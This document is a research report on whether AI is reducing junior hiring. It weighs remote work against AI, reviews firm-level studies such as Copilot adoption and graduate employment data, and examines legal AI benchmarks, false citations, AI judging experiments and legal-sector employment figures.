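Remote work is a more serious alternative to AI as an explanation. Managers find it harder to supervise and train people they rarely meet, so beginners become less attractive to hire. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are mostly ones that people can do from home (rank correlation 0.77). Software developers rank near the top on both measures and janitors near the bottom.

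When Lambert and Schindler analyzed AI exposure and remote work separately, each seemed to explain a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply, often to a level that could be due to chance. They do not rule out large effects of AI on jobs, and their data end in 2025.

The same test gives a different result in the ADP data. Adjusting for remote work reduces the gap for the youngest workers only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. Young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed jobs, even those that can rarely be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two studies use different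 records and define a junior differently, one by the rank of the role and the other by age. Neither team has shown which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, estimate that remote work explains 64 percent of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates. Their post on Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, shows that young graduates' relative unemployment rose during the pandemic and stayed high in jobs that people can do remotely, but soon returned to normal in other jobs. Michigan Public's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026) reports that AI exposure did not explain the divergence from 2022 to 2024, though Harrington stressed that this could change.

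AI and remote work may also have acted together. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic split junior jobs into digital tasks that a machine could handle. A manager who already sends a junior analyst written instructions and gets a spreadsheet back can send the same instructions to AI. If remote firms adopt AI sooner for this reason, adjusting for remote work hides some of AI's effect, just as adjusting for education might.

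### Firms that adopted AI

Comparing firms avoids some of the problems of comparing occupations. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used online résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. They classified workers by job rank instead of age.

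Junior employment at adopters fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms in the six quarters from the start of 2023, again mostly through slower hiring. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. Tasks that AI could do became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, but harder tasks did not noticeably take their place. That contrasts with the lawyer Maria Dymitruk's account of beginners who now evaluate drafts instead of writing them.

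The fall began early, when few firms could have automated much junior work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If employers were too optimistic about AI, some junior jobs could come back. The Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use showed no such shift away from early-career staff, perhaps because encouragement is a much smaller step than hiring someone to build AI into the business.

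Firms that choose AI may differ from others in ways that affect whom they hire. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) reduced this problem by using the timing of firms' scheduled contract reviews. They studied 5,414 firms that already used GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and reviewing code, when its AI assistant, GitHub Copilot, went on sale to companies in January 2023. Large firms find it easier to buy new software during a contract review because their lawyers, security staff and buyers are already looking at the supplier. The review dates were set before Copilot existed, so whether a firm's review came early or late should have been unrelated to its hiring plans or how much remote work it allowed.

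A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than firms still awaiting one, and they hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers. Only about one firm in five had bought Copilot because of the review, so the effect on those firms must have been several times larger than the average. Raymond and Dillon estimate that buying Copilot cut those firms' technical hiring by 29 percent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. They found no rise in departures and no detectable change in total technical staff.

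Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced engineers did not change. Hiring also held up for junior technical jobs that involved less coding. Jobs were at risk only when they were both junior and heavy in coding. This pattern fits the pyramid model within software engineering but is evidence against a general rule that AI replaces junior work first.

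This is the strongest evidence so far that AI reduces junior hiring, though only for one occupation and one product. Microsoft owns GitHub, and Dillon works at Microsoft Research. The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions, so they provide little evidence about newer systems that complete whole projects. Raymond and Dillon partly agree with the sceptics, attributing at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 to the wider economy. Even at firms that never bought Copilot, the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7 to 1.8 percent between January 2022 and December 2024.

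Studies from France and Ireland find a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Terminations fell too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI heavily and other firms. An Irish government report, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI is starting to show an impact in early career jobs*, also found changes mainly in hiring.

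### Young graduates' unemployment

Some young people who miss out on junior jobs in exposed occupations will find other work, so youth unemployment need not rise. SIEPR puts unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a further jump in summer 2026, when new graduates entered the market and AI use at work was widespread. They found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking, or had not yet started looking, added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion. They found some evidence of higher unemployment where remote work was common.

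This result is evidence against the view that AI would have shut graduates out of work by now, but it doesn't contradict the payroll study. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now manages a shop counts as employed, but not in an occupation exposed to AI. The monthly government survey that Fairlie and Wu used also has few respondents in any narrow group, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it too noisy for comparisons by age and occupation.

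### What stable senior employment can show

Senior employment may have held up because experienced workers know things AI can't learn, or because AI has so far reached only the lowest stage that Drago and Laine describe. Both explanations fit the records so far.

If demand for senior workers fell, employment totals would show it only slowly. Suppose a firm cuts all its outside hiring by a fifth and dismisses nobody. Almost all of its 22- to 25-year-olds joined within the past four years, so after four years it has about a fifth fewer of them. If it normally replaces 5 percent of its workers in their forties each year, that group shrinks by only 1 percent a year, or about 4 percent over the four years, which is a fifth of the decline among the young workers.

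Brynjolfsson and colleagues recognise this problem, and their evidence suggests that it can't fully explain how much firms cut hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs. But a moderate fall in demand for experienced workers could easily have gone unnoticed so far. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that seniority rules can produce the same age pattern, because they protect long-serving staff and make recent hires the first to be cut. A senior worker may therefore have kept her job because her employer rarely dismisses anyone, rather than because AI can't do her work.

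Age is also a poor measure of expertise, since a 45-year-old may have retrained last year and a 30-year-old programmer may have a decade's practice. In customer service, employment fell for workers up to 30 and grew for older ones. Yet in the 2023 customer-support study, AI passed on the best agents' methods to beginners, which should have made experience less valuable. The growth among older agents may reflect tacit knowledge that the software missed, but their age alone doesn't show that they are experts. In law, the 22-to-25 group contains few first-year lawyers because most Americans finish law school at 25 or later.

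Evidence of demand for new senior staff is mixed. Entry-level advertisements on the jobs site Indeed fell 7.5 percent in the year to May 2026, while senior ones rose 14.7 percent, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026). Yet people with more than ten years' experience were the largest group applying for the entry-level jobs, which suggests that many could not find anything better or wanted to change fields. In a survey of managers, *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) found that they were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI in place of a junior hire when the task was complex. But the managers also expected to hire fewer experienced workers, so the shift towards experience was only relative.

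Firms can also change which senior workers they hire without hiring fewer of them. After adopting Copilot, firms hired experienced software engineers who had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were more likely to have an advanced degree. Raymond and Dillon also estimate that outside hires into these roles fell by about 13 percent, while internal hires did not change. An experienced engineer with an ordinary record may therefore find it harder to change jobs, even though total senior hiring did not fall.

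Job advertisements suggest that employers changed their senior hiring before their junior hiring. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used a language model to score the tasks in 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 for exposure to AI. Senior jobs were more exposed on average than junior ones, contrary to what the pyramid model suggests. From the third quarter of 2023, about 71 percent of the change in senior jobs' exposure came from employers advertising a different mix of jobs. For junior jobs, employers also rewrote the tasks to a larger extent. These figures describe the content of vacancies, not how many people have jobs, so senior employment could have remained stable even as employers changed their senior hiring.

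Watching whether the gap spreads to older age groups would not be enough to settle the matter. Someone who was 25 when ChatGPT came out is now 28 or 29. As the smaller groups of recruits hired since then get older, employment of people in their thirties will fall in exposed occupations even if nobody in that age group ever loses a job to AI. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time and separate age from years in the occupation. The two explanations then make different predictions:

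| Evidence | If experience gives lasting protection | If replacement is moving upward |
|---|---|---|
| Outside hiring of experienced workers in exposed jobs | Holds up as AI improves | Falls, first for those with least experience |
| Workers hired before 2022 | Keep their jobs and pay | Lose jobs more often or move to worse-paid ones |
| Beginners and veterans of the same age | Only beginners lose ground | Veterans lose ground later |
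| Veterans in jobs that AI has newly learned to do | Do as well as other veterans | Fall behind other veterans |

ADP's records track workers' monthly pay and employers, and résumés show how long each person has worked in an occupation, but neither shows how good someone is at the job. Raymond and Dillon's method would help because suppliers also sell new AI products through scheduled contract reviews. If firms that bought the far more capable coding agents of 2026 because their contract review came early hired fewer experienced engineers, the protection that experience gave against Copilot would look temporary.

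## How well AI does legal work

Tests of AI on legal work can show how close it comes to doing what senior workers do, though employment records can't yet show whether those workers are safe. Law is a good field for these tests because its ranks are clear. Junior lawyers sort documents and look up the law, more experienced ones draft and negotiate, partners advise clients, and a few lawyers become judges. If the pyramid model is right, AI should do worse at the work of each higher rank.

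### Document review

In a lawsuit or a takeover, someone has to go through thousands of emails and contracts to find the few that matter. The review *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds little evidence on how reliable legal AI is, but it describes searching electronic documents for a lawsuit as a well-studied task with established ways of measuring reliability. For example, lawyers can read a random sample of the documents the software rejected. If 5 out of 1,000 are relevant and the software rejected 200,000 in total, it missed about 1,000 relevant ones.

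Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, compared four legal AI products with lawyers in February 2025. The lawyers received the work as ordinary client requests and didn't know they were in a study, according to LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* (2025) reports that AI did better than the lawyers on four of seven tasks, including summarising a document and answering questions about it. The lawyers scored 70.1 percent on research in the US database of company filings, which takes several steps, while the only product that attempted the task scored 55.2 percent, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

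AI can also help people check documents. When a debtor doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but someone should first check the creditor's papers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which people did this faster and more accurately with an AI tool that highlighted and cited the relevant passages. It also describes an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting cut task time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time. This may be because readers can judge a highlighted passage at once but have to reread the document to check a summary.

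Lawyers seem to expect the pyramid's order. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), Cheong, Liu and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work in public defence in the United States. The interviewees saw the most potential for AI in reviewing evidence, less in legal research and talking to clients, and the least in courtroom work and defence strategy.

### Legal research

Finding the law that applies to a client's problem is also largely junior work. In October 2025, Vals AI gave the same 200 research questions to lawyers, ChatGPT and three specialised legal AI products. All four AI products scored higher than the lawyers and within four points of each other, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The lawyers still did better on questions that needed more nuance, according to Scott's *AI beats lawyers at legal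 research, study finds*.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and harder test. Fifteen practising US lawyers, with 15 years' experience on average, wrote and reviewed its 413 questions. Each question has a list of points that a correct answer must contain, about nine on average. An AI model has up to three hours to search the web and a database of court opinions. An answer counts as wrong if it misses even one required point or if even one of its links doesn't lead to the source it names.

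Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the 13 models in the paper, earned 85 percent of the available points but answered only 43 percent of the questions fully correctly. Across all the models, about 41 percent of failed answers lacked at least one of the most heavily weighted points, such as the central legal conclusion.

The best score has since risen to 55.8 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon achieved it in the November 2026 ranking in Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026). The ranking uses 208 of the questions, so Gemini answered 116 correctly, one more than each of the next three models. One of those three, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max, took about five minutes and cost 59 cents per question.

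Vals AI gives no scores for lawyers on these questions, so it's unclear whether a junior lawyer would do better or worse than 56 percent. Three lawyers who graded a sample of the AI answers didn't always agree on which were fully correct; any two of them agreed about 88 percent of the time. Vals AI did test lawyers in the 2025 study, and AI scored higher than they did, but that study graded answers differently.

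The models' failures only partly fit the pyramid model. All of them did worse on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting court decisions. The 13 models in the paper got 20 percent of these questions fully right on average, compared with 30 percent of the other questions. Reconciling authorities is close to judgement-heavy work, so the gap supports the pyramid model. But the field of law made a bigger difference. Across the 91 models in the November ranking, the average score was 49 percent in health law and 16 percent in family law, though there were only 22 family-law questions. Seniority can't explain this 33-point gap, because family lawyers aren't senior to health lawyers.

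### False citations

AI can also hallucinate when doing legal research, which usually means citing a court case or quotation that doesn't exist. Varun Magesh and colleagues found in a 2025 article that leading legal research tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Current systems differ widely in how often they hallucinate. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, an independent test on long legal assignments, counts hallucinations that would mislead a reader on an important point. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 produced 0.03 per assignment, or about one in every 33 assignments. Claude Fable 5.2 produced 0.75, and Muse Spark 1.3 produced 1.68. These figures aren't comparable with the older ones, which were measured by query, and there is no matching rate for practising lawyers. The nearest comparison is from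 vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), in which the company says its product, Vincent AI, led to fewer hallucinations in a trial than law students produced without AI.

The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) from Vaquill, a legal technology company. By Vaquill's count, US decisions in which a lawyer was involved rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. These 582 decisions are about four in ten of the US total. Most of the others probably involve people who had no lawyer.

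The penalties have become heavier. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $15,000 each. In June the Ninth Circuit fined two others $2,500 each and barred them from practising before it for six months, Vaquill reports. A lawyer in one Oregon case had to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026). Elite firms make these mistakes too. Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026 (ComplianceHub, 2026).

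The database can't show how often lawyers who use AI make such mistakes, because nobody knows how many court filings AI helped to write. Judges and opposing lawyers have also become more alert to false citations, so part of the increase may come from better detection. Charlotin said in Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* that some lawyers who file false citations "still win, despite the hallucinations, because they were right on the merits".

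Invented cases are also the easiest errors to prevent, since a computer can look up whether a case exists. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, offers a program that checks references automatically. It is harder to catch a real case that doesn't support the argument, because someone has to read it to find out. Lawyers who skip even the easy check count against the slogan, because they used AI and did worse than a careful colleague would have without it.

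### Drafting

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of AI in legal analysis, in which 59 law students completed realistic assignments with or without GPT-4. Students with GPT-4 were much faster, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better. Where quality improved, the weakest students gained the most, as beginners did in the early experiments on customer support and writing.

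A larger trial with newer tools had better results. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026; first results published in 2025) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons step by step before it answers, and Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources it looks up. The 127 students, from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, each completed six tasks, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit). Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, assigned at random (Law Quadrangle, 2025).

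Vincent and o1-preview both substantially improved the quality of the work on four of the six tasks, according to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Productivity rose significantly on five of the six, by 50 to 130 percent. At the same quality, that would cut a three-hour draft to between 78 minutes and two hours. The tools did especially well on complex tasks such as writing persuasive letters and analyzing complaints, the opposite of what the pyramid model predicts. O1-preview deepened the students' analysis, and Vincent did not increase hallucinations. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial, and the tools' makers provided free access.

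In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, one of the researchers writes that the question that matters is whether lawyers who use AI outperform comparable lawyers who don't, not whether AI can do legal tasks alone. The slogan's plainest claim is that they do, and the trial supports it, at least for law students. But the trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it doesn't show how much the students added.

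A later trial, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, suggests that the person's contribution varies. About 100 law students summarised legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and then revised a memo. Those who used AI for the summary did 50 to 70 percent better on it. They also did better on the next step, when everyone worked without AI. This doesn't show that they had become better lawyers, or settle the fear that AI stops juniors from learning, because they were still working on the same problem and had a better summary to start from.

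In the last step, everyone revised their memo with AI. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. This was the reverse of the problem in the medical trials, with AI spoiling the person's work. A good drafter may need to know when to ignore AI.

Few trials have involved practising lawyers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* mentions a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues in which four software lawyers used AI to check whether companies were complying with data licences. The lawyers saved a lot of time, but the study didn't measure how accuracy changed. Four lawyers are also too few to show whether experienced lawyers gain as much as students do.

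### Long assignments

Most of these tasks are much shorter than the projects a law firm gives its mid-level lawyers. Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, built its Legal Agent Benchmark to test AI on longer assignments. In one, the model receives an internal memo and the contracts of a company about to be sold. It has to find every clause that a change of owner would trigger and write a report for the team handling the deal.

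Vals AI and Artificial Analysis both test models on 120 of these assignments, which Harvey keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives results from 19 November 2026. Artificial Analysis also fails any work that contains a material hallucination, so its scores aren't comparable with Vals AI's. A third company, micro1, has built three smaller tests. Zhang, Esposito and Yang, who all work for micro1, report the best scores on those tests in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026).

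| Test | Best score with partial credit | Best share of tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey's assignments, run by Vals AI | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Harvey's assignments, run by Artificial Analysis | 96.0% | 20.8% |
| LegalReasonBench (long legal problems) | 51% | 0% |
| ContractBench (reviewing contracts) | 58% | Not given |
| RedlineBench (marking up changes to a contract) | 50% | Not given |

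In both runs of Harvey's test, AI meets nearly all the requirements but usually fails the assignment. This is mostly arithmetic. Suppose an assignment has 35 separate requirements and a model has a 96.3 percent chance of meeting each one. It meets all of them with probability

$$0.963^{35} \approx 0.27,$$

close to the best result in the Vals run. To pass nine assignments out of ten, it would have to meet each requirement 99.7 percent of the time.

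How serious these omissions are depends on how easily a lawyer can find them. A report that must meet 35 requirements misses one or two on average, and a supervising lawyer who knew which ones could add them in minutes. But the report doesn't show which clauses the model overlooked, so to be sure that nothing is missing, she would have to read the contracts herself, which is the work she wanted to avoid. Supervisors have the same problem with junior lawyers, and no published scores show whether juniors miss more or less.

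A model's ability in other fields is a poor guide to its score on these assignments. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Remote Labor Index of freelance projects but passed only 5 percent of the assignments in the Vals run. Meta's Muse Ember passed 25 percent at 12 cents per assignment. Gemini 4 Argon led it by two points at more than $10 per assignment, but with 120 assignments, chance could easily explain that gap. Progress has been fast. Zhang and colleagues report that the best score on Harvey's test rose from about 7 percent in May to 25 percent in October.

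### Advising on a disputed lease

The work that partners sell is the least tested. Drozdov and colleagues chose questions with objective answers, so they left out strategy, advising clients, negotiation and decisions under uncertainty. *From Process to Evidence* describes a study of contract law in which law professors generally preferred AI's answers to those of other professors. That is impressive, but explaining the law is only one part of advising a client.

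One of Vals AI's public sample questions illustrates the other parts. A Virginia haulage company needs two refrigerated trailers, so it picks the model and negotiates the cooling specifications with the manufacturer. A finance company buys the trailers for $85,000 each and leases them to the haulier for 60 months at $2,200 a month per trailer. After four months both compressors fail, and two months later the manufacturer goes bankrupt and stops honouring its warranty. The haulier has stopped paying, but the lease makes its payments "absolute and unconditional". Can the haulier stop paying, and is the finance company responsible for the broken trailers?

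The AI answer that Vals AI publishes is no to both questions. Under Virginia law this is a finance lease, because the haulier chose the trailers, the finance company bought them only to lease them out, and the haulier saw the purchase contract before signing the lease. Once a business has accepted goods under such a lease, it has to keep paying even if they break. The answer cites the relevant sections of the state's code and explains how the facts meet each condition. This task is finding the law, which AI can often do well. A lawyer might still have something to add, because the special rule wouldn't apply if the finance company had helped to choose the trailers, and only someone who asked the client would find that out.

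The client also needs to know how likely it is to win. Suppose the haulier made the first six payments, so it still owes 54 payments of $4,400, or $237,600 for the two trailers. Fighting the claim would cost $40,000 in legal fees, and if it loses, it must also pay the other side's $40,000. Leaving aside what the trailers are worth, fighting is cheaper on average than paying only if the probability of winning, $p$, satisfies

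$$40{,}000 + (1-p)\times 277{,}600 < 237{,}600,$$

which means that $p$ must be above about 29 percent. With a 5 percent chance, fighting would cost about $66,000 more on average than paying. The AI answer says the law is against the haulier but gives no probability. The legal benchmarks don't compare AI's forecasts with how real cases ended, so they can't show whether it could supply a reliable one.

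Then the haulier has to decide what it wants. If new compressors cost $10,000 each and it has plenty of customers, it should probably repair the trailers and keep paying. If it has just lost its biggest customer, it may prefer to give up the trailers and limit its debts. A chatbot can list these options and ask about customers and cash. But a benchmark that supplies all the facts can't measure whether the chatbot asks the right questions or whether clients make better decisions afterwards. Drozdov and colleagues suggest that future tests measure when models ask for clarification or defer to a person.

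The haulier's best hope may be negotiation. The law favors the finance company, but a judgment against a bankrupt haulier is worth little, and so are two trailers that can't keep food cold. The company might agree to halve the payments for six months and add the difference to the end of the lease, which would free $13,200 for repairs. RedlineBench tests some of the written side of negotiation, and the best model scored 50 percent. *Harvey Expands Legal Agent Benchmark to Contract Negotiation* (Pinkston, 2026) reports that Harvey added 500 tasks in June on drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts. Neither benchmark shows whether AI could tell from a phone call that the finance company is more worried than it admits.

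Finally, someone has to answer for legal advice, however well AI scores on tests. In the false-citation cases, courts punished the lawyers, not the makers of the AI, so a lawyer who passes on a chatbot's answer is responsible for its mistakes.

### Judging

Some of AI's most striking results in legal work are in judging, the top of the profession. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal was based on a real war crimes case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its versions differed in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and in whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

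Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Legal scholars call decisions that stick to the rules formalist, and those that also respond to fairness or sympathy realist. By that measure, GPT-4o was the formalist and the judges were the realists. (Posner and Saran had Claude write the first draft of their own blog post on the study, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, and edited it lightly.)

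Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a newer model, GPT-5, and a case that 61 federal judges had decided, in which a passenger is hurt in a car accident while getting a lift from a friend. Posner and Saran varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a rule or a standard. A rule might apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while a standard might apply the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute. Lawtee's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time and the judges did not.

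This is the opposite of what the pyramid model implies, because under its assumptions AI should do worst at the top of the profession. One explanation is that the cases suited AI. The judges and the AI received all the facts in writing, and the researchers had decided which answer was legally correct. A trial judge also has to decide which witness is lying and manage the people in the courtroom, which neither experiment tested.

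Whether GPT-5 judged better than the human judges depends on what judges are supposed to do. People plan their lives and businesses around the law, so they need to know in advance how a court will apply it. They can also reasonably object if a likeable defendant gets a more lenient decision than an unpleasant one who did the same thing. If the judges let sympathy sway them on a technical question, such as which state's law applies, they probably made a mistake.

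But rules can't foresee everything. Suppose a tenant has ten days to respond to an eviction claim and responds on the eleventh because she was in hospital. Evicting her would follow the rule, but the people who wrote the rule might have wanted the judge to hear her case. Sympathy can help judges notice such cases, though it can also mislead them. When the law sets a standard instead of a rule, the judge is supposed to weigh the circumstances, so "100 percent correct" can only mean that the model's answers matched the researchers' view of how to weigh them.

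*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes a more basic objection to using AI to interpret contracts and statutes. It argues that any person or computer can produce words about what a text means, but that something more must make those words a legitimate legal interpretation, and that supporters of AI haven't explained what that is. This objection would hold even if AI never made a mistake, so it is a reason to keep human judges but not evidence that they decide more accurately.

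The experiments also matter to lawyers who want to predict what a judge will do. If judges respond to sympathy, a strict reading of the lease could underestimate the haulier's chances, because a judge who feels sorry for a small company may look for a reason to find that it never properly accepted the trailers. An experienced local lawyer may know which judges do this. AI might also learn this from thousands of past decisions, but Posner and Saran asked the models to decide the cases, not to predict how judges would decide them.

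## Jobs in law and radiology, and what protects them besides skill

AI can already find the law, draft contracts and decide simulated appeals, but the United States has more legal jobs than ever. The sector added 2,400 jobs in October 2026, according to Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October*. FindLaw puts the total at 1.2452 million in July, up 1.8 percent from a year before, although total US payrolls shrank by 23,000 that month. Legal employment was already almost 1.18 million in May 2007, according to Best Law Firms' *Hiring for Legal Jobs Is Setting Records. Will the Surge Continue?*, so it has grown by only about 6 percent in 19 years. These totals combine partners, paralegals and receptionists, so a loss of junior posts could easily go unnoticed.

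### Law graduates' first jobs

*Employment for the Class of 2025* (Gray and Taylor, 2026), from the National Association for Law Placement (NALP), reports that 92.8 percent of that year's US law graduates had jobs by March 2026, about ten months after most of them graduated. Only the class of 2024 did better. A record 84.6 percent had jobs that require or anticipate a licence to practise. The American Bar Association's own count, 83 percent, is also a record, according to The Law Reporters' *Law Graduate Employment Hits Record High Again in 2025, ABA Data Shows*.

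The employment rate stayed high because there were fewer law graduates. The number of jobs fell by 7.7 percent to 32,619, while the class shrank by 7.0 percent. If the class had been as large as the previous one, the same number of jobs would have employed only about 86 percent of it. That estimate may be too low, since a larger class might have filled more jobs. Firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 graduates, down 7.5 percent, which was their first reduction since the class of 2014. Their share of the class stayed at 18 percent.

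AI probably had little to do with these numbers. Law firms account for only about a third of the 2,700 lost jobs. Federal hiring fell by 37 percent after the Trump administration froze recruitment, and public-interest groups, many of which had lost federal funding, hired 14 percent fewer graduates. Large firms also hire most of their recruits through summer jobs that students take a year before they graduate and often secure the year before that. They therefore made many of their decisions about the class of 2025 in 2023, when hardly any firm could have handed junior work to AI. Gray raises generative AI only as a possible cause and notes that law firm hiring also fell in 2010 and 2015.

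Later classes will be a better test. Summer programmes shrank again in 2025, so Gray and Taylor expect large firms to hire fewer graduates from the class of 2026 too. Law school applications rose 18 percent in 2025 and, according to The Law Reporters, have risen a further 10 percent since. People who started law school in 2025 will graduate in 2028.

The research company Firm Prospects found a much steeper fall at the top firms. It counted 4,613 new graduates hired by the 100 largest US firms in 2025, 22 percent fewer than in 2024, according to *Var tredje junior jurist rädd att förlora jobbet till AI* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish news site Realtid. If NALP's 6,588 hires included all 4,613, the other large firms would have had to raise their hiring by more than 60 percent to keep the overall fall to NALP's 7.5 percent. The two organisations probably count different hires,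 so the size of the fall is uncertain. It also varies by firm, and Baker Botts, a large Texan firm, hired 84 new associates this year, compared with 86 the year before.

Median starting pay rose 5.3 percent to $100,000 across all employers but fell 3.1 percent to $155,000 at law firms. The law-firm median could have fallen without any firm cutting salaries. A third of law-firm salaries are $225,000, the standard rate at many of the largest firms, so the median can drop if those firms hire a smaller share of the graduates who enter private practice.

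### Associates, partners and support staff

Associates are salaried lawyers who have not become partners. Equity partners own the firm and share its profits, while non-equity partners have the title without a full share of the ownership. Thomson Reuters' *2025 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2025) gives each rank's share of the lawyers at US firms, using data from 183 of them:

| Rank | 2005–09 average | 2020–24 average |
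|---|---|---|
| Equity partners | 31.2% | 27.8% |
| Non-equity partners | 14.3% | 19.1% |
| Associates | 44.5% | 40.2% |
| Other lawyers | 10.0% | 13.0% |

The associates' share fell by 4.3 percentage points, but the largest changes came right after the 2008 financial crisis. The share has not changed since 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. Thomson Reuters nevertheless lists generative AI among the reasons firms hire fewer junior associates.

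Associates lost share because the ranks between them and equity partners grew. The number of associates per equity partner barely changed, from 1.43 in the first period to 1.45 in the second. Miranda (2026), in *Q2 2026 LFFI analysis*, found that associates worked 1.55 hours for every hour equity partners worked at the end of 2025, the highest ratio on record. The ratio is usually lower in the first half of the year, and it was 1.47 in the first half of 2026. Firms were hiring during this recent rise, unlike at the previous peak of 1.44 in late 2008, when associates had to absorb the work of colleagues who had been laid off.

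If associates are the base of the pyramid, this is the opposite of what the pyramid model predicts. But an associate can be a beginner or have eight years' experience, and Colliander reports that nearly half of the associates hired in 2025 came from another firm. Firms could be giving associates more work while hiring fewer beginners. The ratio also rises if equity partners bill fewer hours.

Official projections also cover the lower-paid legal occupations. The figures for lawyers come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Those for the other two occupations come from O*NET OnLine's *California Employment Trends* and *National Employment Trends*, which reproduce BLS data.

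| Occupation | Jobs, 2024 | Projected jobs, 2034 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 864,800 | 900,700 | +4% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 376,200 | 376,800 | 0% |
| Legal secretaries | 156,300 | 147,300 | −6% |

A year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) projected that employment would grow 1.2 percent for paralegals and 5.2 percent for lawyers over the decade to 2033. The newest edition of the projections, from August 2026, shows legal occupations as a group growing about as fast as the average to 2035, with 82,600 openings a year. The Professions Cloud's *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* (2026), a guide for people who use AI tools at work, puts growth for lawyers at 5 percent. Lawyers' pay has also risen faster than paralegals'. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the median rose 5.6 percent for lawyers, to $159,670, and 3.1 percent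 for paralegals, to $62,890.

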